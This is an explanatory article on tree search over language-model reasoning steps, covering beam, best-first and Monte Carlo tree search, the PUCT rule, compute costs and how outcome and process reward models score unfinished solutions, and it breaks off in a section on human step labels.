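# Tree search over reasoning steps guided by learned heuristics: how it differs from human deliberation and what it can and cannot guarantee

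## What tree search over reasoning steps is

Tree search over reasoning steps is a method for having a language model explore several lines of reasoning on a problem instead of one. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and by default it writes a solution straight through. Under tree search, a controlling program stops the model after each reasoning step, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph, and has it generate several alternative next steps. The controlling program then scores the unfinished solutions and continues those with the best scores. The scores usually come from a second model, which its developers trained on rewards, which are signals that show whether earlier solutions were right.

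*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on answering without changing the model. Researchers have often compared the method with human deliberation, which raises the question of whether people really think this way. A second question is what the method can guarantee, given that its choices depend on scores that may be wrong. Much of the published evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and comes from models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those experiments show how the mechanisms work but do not establish the limits of current systems.

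### One puzzle, solved along a line and as a tree

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of them once and equals 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. Each step combines two numbers and replaces them with the result, so a solution takes three steps.

Suppose a model begins with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The puzzle can still be solved from there, but only if the next step is 10 − 4 = 6. If the model instead continues with 4 + 4 = 8, it is left with 8 and 10, and no operation on those two numbers gives 24. Unless it backtracks in the text it generates, it will finish with a wrong answer.

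Now let the controlling program ask for three candidate first steps:

- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13
- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13

The first two can still reach 24, but the third, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, cannot, though this isn't obvious at a glance (13 + 13 = 26 is close). Say the three get scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the program keeps the best two and asks for next steps from each. The first might yield 10 − 4 = 6 and, again, the bad step 4 + 4 = 8, which now ruins only one branch instead of the whole attempt. The second might yield 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 + 9 = 15. Two of these four continuations leave 4 and 6, and if they score well, the last step is 4 × 6 = 24.

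The parts of this procedure have names, which vary from paper to paper. The following are the ones in use here.

| Part | What it is | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | A chunk of text that counts as one move | "13 − 9 = 4" |
| State | The problem together with the steps so far; a node of the tree | The four numbers plus that line |
| Policy | The language model in its role of proposing next steps, each with a probability | The source of the three candidates |
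| Evaluator | A learned model that scores a state or a finished answer; many papers say "verifier" | The source of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Selection rule | The rule that settles which states to explore next | Keep the best two |
| Final answer | The result at the end of the path that the program returns | (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24 |

This search is a beam search because it keeps a fixed number of states at each depth; other selection rules exist. A heuristic is any estimate used to choose among states, such as the evaluator's score or the policy's probability. An exact checker, by contrast, is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a result is correct. A checker for the Game of 24 needs only a few lines of code.

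The result depends heavily on the scores. If 4 + 9 = 13 had scored highest and the program had kept only one state, the search would have failed at its first move, however well it did everything afterwards. This puzzle doesn't need an evaluator, since a computer can try all of the possible sequences of operations (at most 3,888), but most problems of interest are far too large for that.

### What tree search has to beat

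Tree search uses more compute than asking the model once, so it should be compared with simpler methods. The simplest baseline is a single attempt, usually with a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before the answer. The next is repeated sampling, in which a program independently draws many complete solutions, which differ because the model generates text partly at random. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of these solutions is correct, and a method that only selects among them cannot solve a larger share.

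There are two common ways to pick an answer from several sampled solutions. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no evaluator, but it works only when different solutions can give the same answer, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters but not essays. Best-of-N samples N solutions and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. It is the baseline most similar to tree search, because both rely on an evaluator. Unlike best-of-N, which scores only finished solutions, tree search scores partial ones, so the evaluator has less information and a bad score can remove a path before it is complete.

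In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested several of these methods with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that sorts puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt with chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 attempts | 9% |
| Coverage of 100 attempts | 49% |
| Tree search, one state kept per step | 45% |
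| Tree search, five states kept per step | 74% |

If every puzzle had the same 4 percent chance of being solved per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 98 percent. The actual coverage was half that, so the chances must have been very uneven, with many puzzles that the model almost never solved by writing straight through. Yao and colleagues also found that around 60 percent of attempts had already failed after the first step, with openings such as 4 + 9. When early mistakes are this common, it helps to compare first steps before building on one.

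The tree search achieved this gain while generating less text, about 5,500 tokens per puzzle compared with about 6,700 for the hundred attempts. However, Yao and colleagues put its cost higher, at 74 cents per puzzle compared with 47.

Two cautions apply to this experiment. The evaluator was GPT-4 itself, prompted to rate each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", rather than a model trained on rewards. The experiment also did not include best-of-N with the same evaluator, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from scoring early and how much from scoring at all.

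A smaller test in the same paper compared the effects of a weaker evaluator and a weaker policy. Tree search solved 19 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5 in both roles, 64 percent with GPT-4 proposing steps and GPT-3.5 scoring them, and 31 percent with those roles reversed. Compared with using GPT-4 in both roles, the weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 points and the weaker policy lowered it by 43. An evaluator can only choose among the steps the policy proposes, and on this puzzle the proposals were the bottleneck, as Yao and colleagues concluded.

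### From heuristic search to Tree of Thoughts

The idea goes back to the first years of artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who completed a theorem-proving program called the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw in 1956, gave a general account in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They argued that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. If each state has B successors, a tree of depth D has B^D branches, which become too many for any machine or person to go through as D grows. Problem solvers therefore have to use heuristics to search selectively.

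Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random through the space of candidates, no searcher could do better than chance. Selective search helps only when unfinished states contain some information about where the solutions are and the searcher can detect it, which is what an evaluator is meant to do.

Newell and Simon had people in mind as well as machines, and they drew many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, a program of about 1957, from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. Chess programs of the day sometimes grew trees of a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, and Newell and Simon doubted that brute force would ever make up for poor selection of branches. Brute force worked better in chess than they expected. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 with a very fast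 search and an evaluation function that experts had written and tuned by hand.

That approach did not work well for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, nobody could write down good heuristics for the game, so programs had to learn them. Good heuristics were indispensable because Go is so large. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. The paper's program, AlphaGo, used two neural networks. The policy network, first trained on 30 million positions from human games, kept the tree narrow by proposing likely moves. The value network kept it shallow by estimating who would win from a given position, so the search could stop early. AlphaGo combined the two in a Monte Carlo tree search, which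 repeatedly descends the tree, evaluates a leaf and updates averages along the path. It beat the European champion by five games to none.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used no human games. It started from random play and the rules, and learned both its policy and its evaluations by playing against itself. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while the leading conventional program, Stockfish, examined 70 million, and AlphaZero won their match without losing a game. Silver and colleagues called searching fewer positions more selectively arguably more "human-like". The resemblance is limited, because at a minute per move AlphaZero examined nearly five million positions, far more than a grandmaster's hundred branches.

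*Tree of Thoughts* applied the scheme to text and made a stronger claim about people. Yao and colleagues started from dual-process psychology, which distinguishes a fast, automatic mode of thought ("System 1") from a slow, deliberate one ("System 2"). They likened a language model's word-by-word writing to System 1 and proposed tree search as System 2. For the search itself, they drew on Newell, Shaw and Simon, and described exploration guided by heuristics as characteristic of human problem solving. Two years later, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still introduced test-time scaling as akin to System 2 reasoning.

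This is a fair account of where the design came from, but there was no new evidence for it as a claim about how people think. The experiments counted solved puzzles, compared pieces of writing and scored small crosswords. They didn't record which steps a person considers, in what order, or when a person gives up on a line of reasoning and turns back. A program could solve every puzzle in the set in a way that no human does.

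### Why games were the easier case

The success of AlphaZero made it natural to expect the same from language models. But chess and Go have properties that open text lacks.

In chess, the moves are fixed. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. Text has no such list, so the designer decides where one step ends and the next begins. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a step was a word or two for crosswords, an equation for the Game of 24 and a whole plan for a piece of writing. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search to train a reasoning model, cuts the text every 256 tokens, a length chosen after trials of 128, 512 and 1,024 as well. Nothing in text prevents an illegal move either, so a model can write 13 − 9 = 5 and continue from there.

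A game also ends with an undisputed result, since the rules determine whether the final position is a win, a draw or a loss. AlphaZero trained its evaluations on that result. The Game of 24 and programming tasks with good tests have similarly clear results, but essays do not. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade passages from their writing task for coherence, and tree search averaged 7.56 out of 10 against 6.93 for chain of thought. GPT-4 had also voted on which passages to keep during the search, so its high grade is weak evidence. A blind comparison by some of the paper's own authors is better evidence. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and saw little difference in the other 38.

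Looking ahead also takes longer with a language model. A common way to judge a state is a rollout, which means continuing from that state to the end and checking the result. AlphaGo's fast rollout policy picked a move in two millionths of a second. A language model has to generate every token of the continuation, and a single path in *DeepSearch* can be up to 16,384 tokens long.

Text does have one advantage in that there is no opponent, so the search only has to find a good path, as Wei and colleagues point out.

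*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports running into these difficulties with Monte Carlo tree search modeled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which it lists among its unsuccessful attempts. The space of possible texts was too large. The evaluator guided every step, so its quality limited the quality of the result, and unlike AlphaGo's, it could not be made to keep improving through the model's own searches. The paper does not conclude that the method fails in general, and it says search can help when the model is answering if a good evaluator is already available.

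Wei and colleagues draw much the same distinction in their 2026 survey. They report that in mathematics and programming, where the finished answer can be checked numerically or with a test suite, tree search commonly gains 10 to 40 percent over a single attempt that always takes the most probable next word. In open-ended writing, the gains are usually marginal. When the evaluator's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, further search can make the answers worse.

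## How the tree is grown and which branch is explored next

Most tree searches over reasoning steps repeat the same cycle. The program picks a state, has the policy sample several next steps from it, removes duplicates, has the evaluator score the rest, and updates its records. It stops when it has used up its budget or found a solution that scores well enough. The algorithms differ mainly in how they pick the next state.

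### One cycle, step by step

The program generates candidate steps from a state by repeatedly sampling a continuation from the policy, stopping each one at an end marker such as a line break. Each candidate's probability under the policy is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) rescale the sampled candidates' probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaled numbers serve as priors, which are estimates of how promising each step is before the search explores beyond it.

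Some systems filter the candidates immediately. In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes each step as a line of reasoning with matching Python code. The system runs this code together with the code from earlier steps and drops any candidate that fails to run. This filter can miss code that runs but computes the wrong thing.

Sampling also produces repeats. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, give the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", which a simple program treats as two states and explores twice. They sampled between 2 and 10 next steps from each of 1,000 states and grouped the steps with similar meanings. The number of steps per group rose with the number sampled, so larger samples contained more repetition. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, sampling ten steps instead of five raised accuracy by only 0.5 points.

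To address this, Wang and colleagues converted each new state into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged states whose embeddings were close together. The ready-made embedding model was often insensitive to numbers, a serious fault in mathematics, so they trained it further on pairs of states labeled as equivalent or different. In one type of search, merging reduced the text generated per GSM8K problem from 2,470 tokens to 880, and accuracy rose from 82.4 to 83.6 percent.

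The evaluator then scores the remaining states (the next section explains how it learns to do so). If it scores each step separately, the program has to combine those scores into one for the whole path. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists four common ways to do this: the minimum, the product, the sum and the average. These can rank the same paths very differently. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have an average of 0.95 but a product of only about 0.60, so multiplication penalizes long solutions. An average, however, can stay high despite a single fatal error. If one of the ten steps scores 0.1 instead, the average is still 0.87, while the minimum falls to 0.1 and the product to 0.06.

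Monte Carlo tree search ends each cycle with a backup, which uses the new scores to update the values of earlier states on the path. Beam search and best-first search usually skip this step and leave each state with its first score.

### Only sampled steps enter the tree

Because text has no list of legal moves, the tree contains only the steps that the policy wrote, and no evaluator can select a step that is missing. Suppose a solution needs a step that the policy writes 5 percent of the time. Five independent samples will all miss it in 77 percent of cases, and 24 samples will all miss it in 29 percent. If the program samples from each state only once, later visits to that state return to the same candidates.

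Using several models can widen the choice of next steps. In *Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search*, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), the search selects which model from a pool writes the next step. They report improvements of 3.6 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 4.3 percent on another set of mathematics questions. Another way to widen the choice is to return to a state and sample more steps from it, as *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) does.

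Training can make the problem worse, because search benefits from variety and training a policy on rewards concentrates its probability on a few high-reward answers, as Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*. They added a term to the training objective that encourages exploration, and accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.3 percent over the strongest alternatives. The gains were largest in combination with methods such as majority voting, so this is only indirect evidence about tree search.

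### What a node contains and how long a step should be

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues distinguish three designs for the nodes of the tree.

| Node | What a move does | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial trace | Adds a step | All the reasoning so far |
| State and action | Adds a step | Mainly the latest step |
| Whole solution | Revises the solution | A finished answer |

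An evaluator that reads the whole partial trace can detect when a new step contradicts an earlier one, but it has more text to process. Judging only a state and an action shortens the input and makes the judgment more local. When each node is a complete draft of the solution, the model produces a new node by criticizing and rewriting an old one. This suits programming because a test suite usually needs a complete program to run.

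*Wider or Deeper?* searches over drafts of this kind. At each step, the program either generates a new draft or refines an existing one. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which means it keeps a probability distribution over each option's score, draws a random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results so far has a wide distribution, so it still gets chosen now and then.

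The length of a step also affects how much computation the search needs. For a solution of 500 tokens written in ten lines, the tree is 500 levels deep if each move is a token, but only ten if each move is a line. Each level then has far more possible moves, because the model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens but practically no limit to the lines it could write, so a handful of samples covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. Shorter steps let the program abandon a mistake sooner, but it has to make more decisions and call the evaluator more often. Longer steps make a smaller tree but give less precise feedback, since a low score for a paragraph doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

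### Beam search, best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search, which solved the Game of 24 puzzle in the previous section, works level by level. At each depth it keeps the k best-scoring states and discards the rest. When the paths reach an answer or a depth limit, it returns the one with the best score.

Language models have long used a form of beam search to generate text, with the model's own probabilities as the scores. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a search over reasoning steps can replace those probabilities with a much more sophisticated evaluator.

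Greedy best-first search doesn't go level by level:

1. Keep a list of all the states that have not been expanded.
2. Take the state with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree.
3. Sample next steps from it, score the new states and add them to the list.
4. Repeat until the search finds a solution or the budget runs out.

In the Game of 24 example, the opening 13 − 9 = 4 scored 0.8 and 10 − 4 = 6 scored 0.6. Best-first search would expand 13 − 9 = 4 first. If all of its continuations scored below 0.6, the search would go back and try 10 − 4 = 6. A beam search that kept only one state could not go back because it would already have discarded 10 − 4 = 6.

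This flexibility has a drawback when the scores are noisy. Wang and colleagues sampled ten correct solutions for each problem and found that the evaluator often gave them quite different scores, especially on hard problems. A best-first search guided by such scores can keep jumping between paths and run out of budget before it completes the right one. A related algorithm, A*, ranks states by the cost of the path so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost.

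Monte Carlo tree search keeps two records for each step, a count of visits and an average value, and revises them as it goes:

1. Selection: start from the root and repeatedly move to the child with the best combination of value and exploration bonus, until reaching a state with no children.
2. Expansion: sample next steps from that state and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluation: score the new states with the evaluator, or complete the reasoning with a rollout and check the answer.
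4. Backup: update the visit counts and values along the path to the root.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then choose a step from the root, usually the one with the most visits.

A low early score does less damage here than in the other two algorithms, because the exploration bonus can bring the search back to the step and new results can then raise its average.

### The PUCT rule

Many of these systems use a selection rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees). It appears in the same form in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *Policy of Thoughts* (2026). At each state, the program chooses the step with the largest value of

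Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where:

- Q is the average value of the results found so far through this step
- P is the step's prior, its probability under the policy
- n is the number of visits to this step
- N is the total number of visits to all the steps available from the same state
- c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts.

The second part of the formula is the exploration bonus. It is large for steps that the policy gives a high probability and shrinks as the search visits them.

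Suppose steps A, B and C have one visit each, and c = 1. Then N = 3 and n = 1, so each step's bonus is its prior times √3 / 2 (about 0.87).

| Step | Prior P | Value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

The search explores B next, although the policy gave A twice the probability. If the evaluator had given B a value of 0.3 and no other score had changed, B's total would have been 0.56, the lowest of the branches, and the search would have explored A.

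Suppose the search explores B next and finds a state worth 0.5. B's average falls to 0.6, its visit count rises to 2, and N rises to 4. The totals are now 1.00 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C, so the search explores A next. It would have explored B again only if the new state had scored above 0.9. The rule therefore tends to spread early visits across the steps, even when one step looks clearly better.

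Implementation details can change which step is selected. With c = 2, A would have won the first round by 1.44 to 1.22, because a larger c gives more weight to the policy's priors. Wei and colleagues list values of c from 1 to 4 as typical for mathematics. Some versions define N as the number of visits to the parent state. If that count includes the visit that created the three steps, N is 4 from the start, and A and B tie at 1.00 with the original c.

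An older rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), leaves out the policy's priors. In the version given by Wei and colleagues in their 2025 survey, the program picks the step that maximizes Q + c · √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent state. Steps with equal visit counts get equal bonuses, so in the first round of the example UCT would rank the steps by value alone, in the order B, C, A. Guan and colleagues used UCT in rStar-Math.

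Under PUCT, the bonus of an unvisited step grows with N, so given enough rollouts the search eventually tries every step in the tree. In practice, the search can end before it has visited some of them. With c = 1, a step with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.1 after 100 visits to its siblings, and Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts as the usual range in mathematics.

### Averages and maximums in the backup

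The usual backup averages the results. If a step has value Q after n visits and the next result is v, its new value is (n · Q + v) / (n + 1), which is how B went from 0.7 to 0.6. The alternative is to give each step the value of the best result found below it.

With perfect scores, the maximum would be the better choice, since a solver needs only one path that works. Suppose a step has ten continuations, one that leads to the solution and nine that are dead ends. The maximum is 1, and the average after one visit to each is 0.1. Averaging can therefore rank this step below one whose continuations are all mediocre. The problem shrinks if later visits concentrate on the good continuation, because they raise the average toward 1.

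Noise in the evaluator's scores is a reason to value a step by the average score of the states below it rather than the largest. Suppose ten states below a step all have a true value of 0.5, and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of the ten scores will usually be within about 0.03 of the truth. The largest score will be about 0.65 on average, and with a hundred states it will be about 0.75. The maximum rises just because the search has scored more states, so the steps it explores most will look best. Averaging avoids this effect, but it can't remove an error that the scores share. If the evaluator rates a whole type of reasoning 0.2 too high, the average will also be 0.2 too high.

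Wei and colleagues recommend using the maximum for programming, where a test suite gives a reliable pass or fail, and the average for mathematics, where the scores vary more. Some systems compromise by combining a state's current value with that of its best child.

Both kinds of backup pass only numbers up the tree, and only along one path. *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also shares text between branches. It stores steps with very high scores as examples to follow and steps with very low scores as mistakes to avoid, and uses both to guide later steps throughout the tree. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, it correctly answered 65.1 percent of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 64.7 percent for the best competing search. The accuracy is practically the same, but Cheng and colleagues report that PRISM-MCTS needed only half as many trajectories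 (paths through the tree). However, a wrong score can now misdirect the search in every branch instead of one.

Their tests also included ReST-MCTS*, an earlier search method guided by a process reward model. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it scored 20 percent with GPT-4.1-mini, while the same model without search scored 48.7 percent.

### How to count the compute

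Papers often report how many tokens the policy generates. Wang and colleagues did so for several methods on GSM8K, using a policy and an evaluator that they built from Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens generated per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 65.7% | 80 |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 830 |
| Best-of-N | 81.9% | 830 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 |
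| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Best-first search with merged duplicates | 83.6% | 880 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 |

Most of the gain over majority voting came from having an evaluator at all. Monte Carlo tree search scored 1.9 points higher than best-of-N but generated about 13 times as much text, and best-of-N was not run with an equally large budget. The fairest comparison is between best-of-N and best-first search with merged duplicates, which generated similar amounts of text. Best-first search scored 1.7 points higher on 1,319 problems, a difference small enough that chance could account for part of it.

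Even that comparison may favor tree search, because generated tokens leave out the work of the evaluator, which a tree search calls far more often. To make such costs visible, Wei and colleagues propose an approximate formula for the compute spent on a problem:

C ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

P_policy and P_eval are the numbers of parameters in the two models, and T_policy and T_eval are the numbers of tokens they process. The factor of 2 comes from the rule of thumb that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. C_verify is the compute used by any other checks, such as running a test suite.

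The evaluator can use more compute than the policy. On a single path of ten steps with 50 tokens each, the policy generates 500 tokens. If the evaluator rereads the path from the beginning after every step, it processes 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750 tokens. With two models of the same size, the evaluator would account for about 85 percent of the compute. If it saves its intermediate results and processes only the new tokens, its share falls to half. Wei and colleagues conclude from published studies that spending about 20 to 30 percent of the compute on evaluation works well, which usually requires a smaller evaluator or fewer calls.

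They also want papers to report how long a search takes, because two searches with equal compute can differ greatly in speed. Beam search can extend all its states at once, but in Monte Carlo tree search each descent depends on the results of earlier ones, so a simple version has to run them one after another. Kim and colleagues ran several descents at the same time and counted the unfinished ones as visits. In the example above, if one descent is already exploring B, B's visit count rises to 2 and N rises to 4. The totals become 1.00 for A and 0.90 for B, so the next descent goes to A instead of duplicating the work.

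Kim and colleagues also stopped searches early when a solution had scored well enough or when none seemed likely to. If a path's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, and no step can score above 1, adding steps can never raise the path's score. Once every unexpanded state is below the threshold for an acceptable solution, continuing the search cannot produce one. This happened in only about 5 percent of cases on a set of 500 competition problems, so they relaxed the test to ignore branches with a poor first step. With all these changes, the time within which 99 percent of requests finished fell by a factor of up to 2.83. However, the decision to stop depends on the evaluator, so the search will miss a correct path if its score is too low.

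In their experiments, Monte Carlo tree search with 12 rollouts generated fewer tokens than beam search with eight states and was slightly more accurate, whereas in the tests of Wang and colleagues it generated about seven times as many. Such token counts depend on the settings as much as on the algorithm, and they are a poor guide to what a larger search budget would achieve. When Guan and colleagues increased the number of search trajectories from 8 to 64, the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH rose only from 89.4 to 90 percent.

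### ReSCALE, a complete system from 2026

Ugadiarov and colleagues built ReSCALE to find out why larger budgets sometimes make a tree search worse. Its policy is the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, which they trained on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and Game of 24 puzzles. A reasoning step is one line of text. The evaluator has the same architecture with an extra output for the score, and they trained it on sampled solutions, some with right final answers and some with wrong ones.

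To choose the next line of a solution, ReSCALE does the following:

1. The policy samples a set of candidate lines, and the program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing candidates by their probabilities without drawing any of them twice.
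3. The program divides its budget into rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one, a method called Sequential Halving. With 8 candidates and 24 descents, it makes one descent from each of the 8, then two from each of the best 4, then four from each of the best 2.
4. Each descent follows the tree down to a state without children. There the policy samples new lines, the evaluator scores them, and a running average carries the result back up.
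5. The program adds the winning line to the solution and searches again from there.

Within each descent, ReSCALE chooses lines by combining the priors with the values. For an unvisited line, it mixes the evaluator's estimate with the average value of the visited alternatives, which reduces the influence of any one unreliable score.

The halving step ranks each candidate by the sum of its random number, the logarithm of its prior, and its value multiplied by 50 plus the highest visit count. After the first round, that multiplier is 51. A candidate with six times the prior of another gains ln 6, or about 1.8 points, but a value difference of only 0.035 offsets this. The policy therefore strongly influences which candidates enter the halving step, but the evaluator largely determines which one is selected.

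Ugadiarov and colleagues compared ReSCALE with a standard AlphaZero-style search that used PUCT with the same policy and evaluator. The GSM8K results below are averages over several settings.

| Budget | Tokens | PUCT search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Best-of-N with 32 solutions and the same evaluator scored 53.4 percent with 3,500 tokens, so both searches did better even on the small budget. Their lead was much larger on the Game of 24, where they averaged 72 to 74 percent on the small budget while best-of-N reached 54 percent. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that most attempts at this puzzle go wrong at the first step.

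With the large budget, the PUCT search fell back almost to the level of best-of-N on GSM8K. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined its failures and found that it had put most of its visits into a few steps and then chosen the most visited one, even though alternatives might have been better. Sequential Halving prevents this by guaranteeing every candidate it compares a share of the budget. In a separate test in which ReSCALE scored 60.1 percent, replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7.

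The evaluator was the same throughout, so the selection rule alone accounts for the difference between the two searches. But going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens and raised ReSCALE's accuracy by only half a point, which is less than the variation between settings.

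## How rewards are turned into a score for unfinished reasoning

ReSCALE's evaluator had to score half-written solutions, although its training data recorded only whether finished solutions had the right answer. Most evaluators have this problem. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. A reward of 0 shows that a ten-step solution went wrong somewhere, but not at which step. Working out which steps led to a result is called credit assignment.

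*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) formally defines the two main kinds of evaluator. An outcome reward model takes a problem q and a finished solution x and outputs ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model scores a single step given the earlier ones. For step t, it outputs PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), the probability that the step is correct. In practice, developers often train process reward models on labels that measure something other than correctness.

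### Three quantities that papers call "the value"

Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, and the policy has written two different first steps:

- State A: divide top and bottom by 2, which gives 8/32.
- State B: cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, which gives 1/4.

Canceling digits is not a valid operation, but here it happens to give the right answer, 1/4. Suppose the policy finishes correctly 95 percent of the time from A, where it still has some dividing to do, and 99 percent of the time from B.

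| Quantity | State A | State B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness: is the last step valid? | 1 | 0 | A |
| Success rate: how often does the current policy reach the right answer from here? | 0.95 | 0.99 | B |
| Solvability: does any continuation reach the right answer? | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Step correctness can also be high when the other two are zero. In the Game of 24 example, 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but no way of combining the remaining 10, 13 and 13 gives 24.

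The success rate depends on the policy, so the same state can have a value of 0.05 for a weak model and 0.9 for a strong one. Solvability is independent of the policy, but in open text it rarely distinguishes one state from another. A model can always write that its last step was wrong and start again, so nearly every state is solvable unless the program limits the length or the allowed moves.

If only the final answer matters and the program will make one more attempt, the score should be the success rate. If the program will make many attempts, solvability matters more, because even from a state with a success rate of 0.05, the policy has a 99 percent chance of reaching at least one right answer in 100 tries. If the reasoning itself has to be right, as in a proof, the score should measure step correctness.

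Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, similarly distinguish judging the current step from predicting future success, and point out that the distinction affects how a program should combine scores along a path. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct. But if three successive states each have a success rate of 0.6, the chance of success after the last one is 0.6, not 0.6³ (about 0.22). For evaluators trained on rollouts, they got better results from the last step's score alone than from the product or the minimum. For evaluators trained on step labels from people or a language model, the product and the minimum worked better.

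Some systems combine several quantities into one score. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, which scores a node by a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward.

### Learning from final outcomes

The cheapest way to train a scoring model is to use only final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions per problem from a model based on GPT-4 and checked the answers automatically. They then trained an outcome reward model to predict, at every token, whether the solution's answer was right. The target for every token was 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They used only the prediction at the last token, but the prediction at an earlier token can serve as a score for unfinished reasoning.

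Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

−[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

where y is the target and r is the model's prediction. If 100 sampled solutions pass through the same state and 30 of them end with the right answer, the total loss is smallest at r = 0.30. The method therefore estimates the success rate of the policy that wrote the solutions. Long passages of text rarely recur, however, so most states in the training data have only one outcome, and the model has to generalize from similar ones.

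This leaves the model to learn which steps caused a failure (credit assignment). When a solution goes wrong at step 7, the six correct steps before it also get a target of 0. Lightman and colleagues explain that this is worst on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error, so another failure label adds little information.

A score for each state can still help locate an error. If the estimated success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.1 after a step, that step probably contains the error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests this idea by classifying steps according to the change in a reward model's score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead has the evaluator examine the solution in writing before it gives a verdict. The evaluator is rewarded only for a correct verdict on the outcome, but checking the steps carefully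 tends to produce correct verdicts, so it also gets better at judging steps.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The labelers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, so they would not favor one route. In the main phase, they stopped at the first wrong step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

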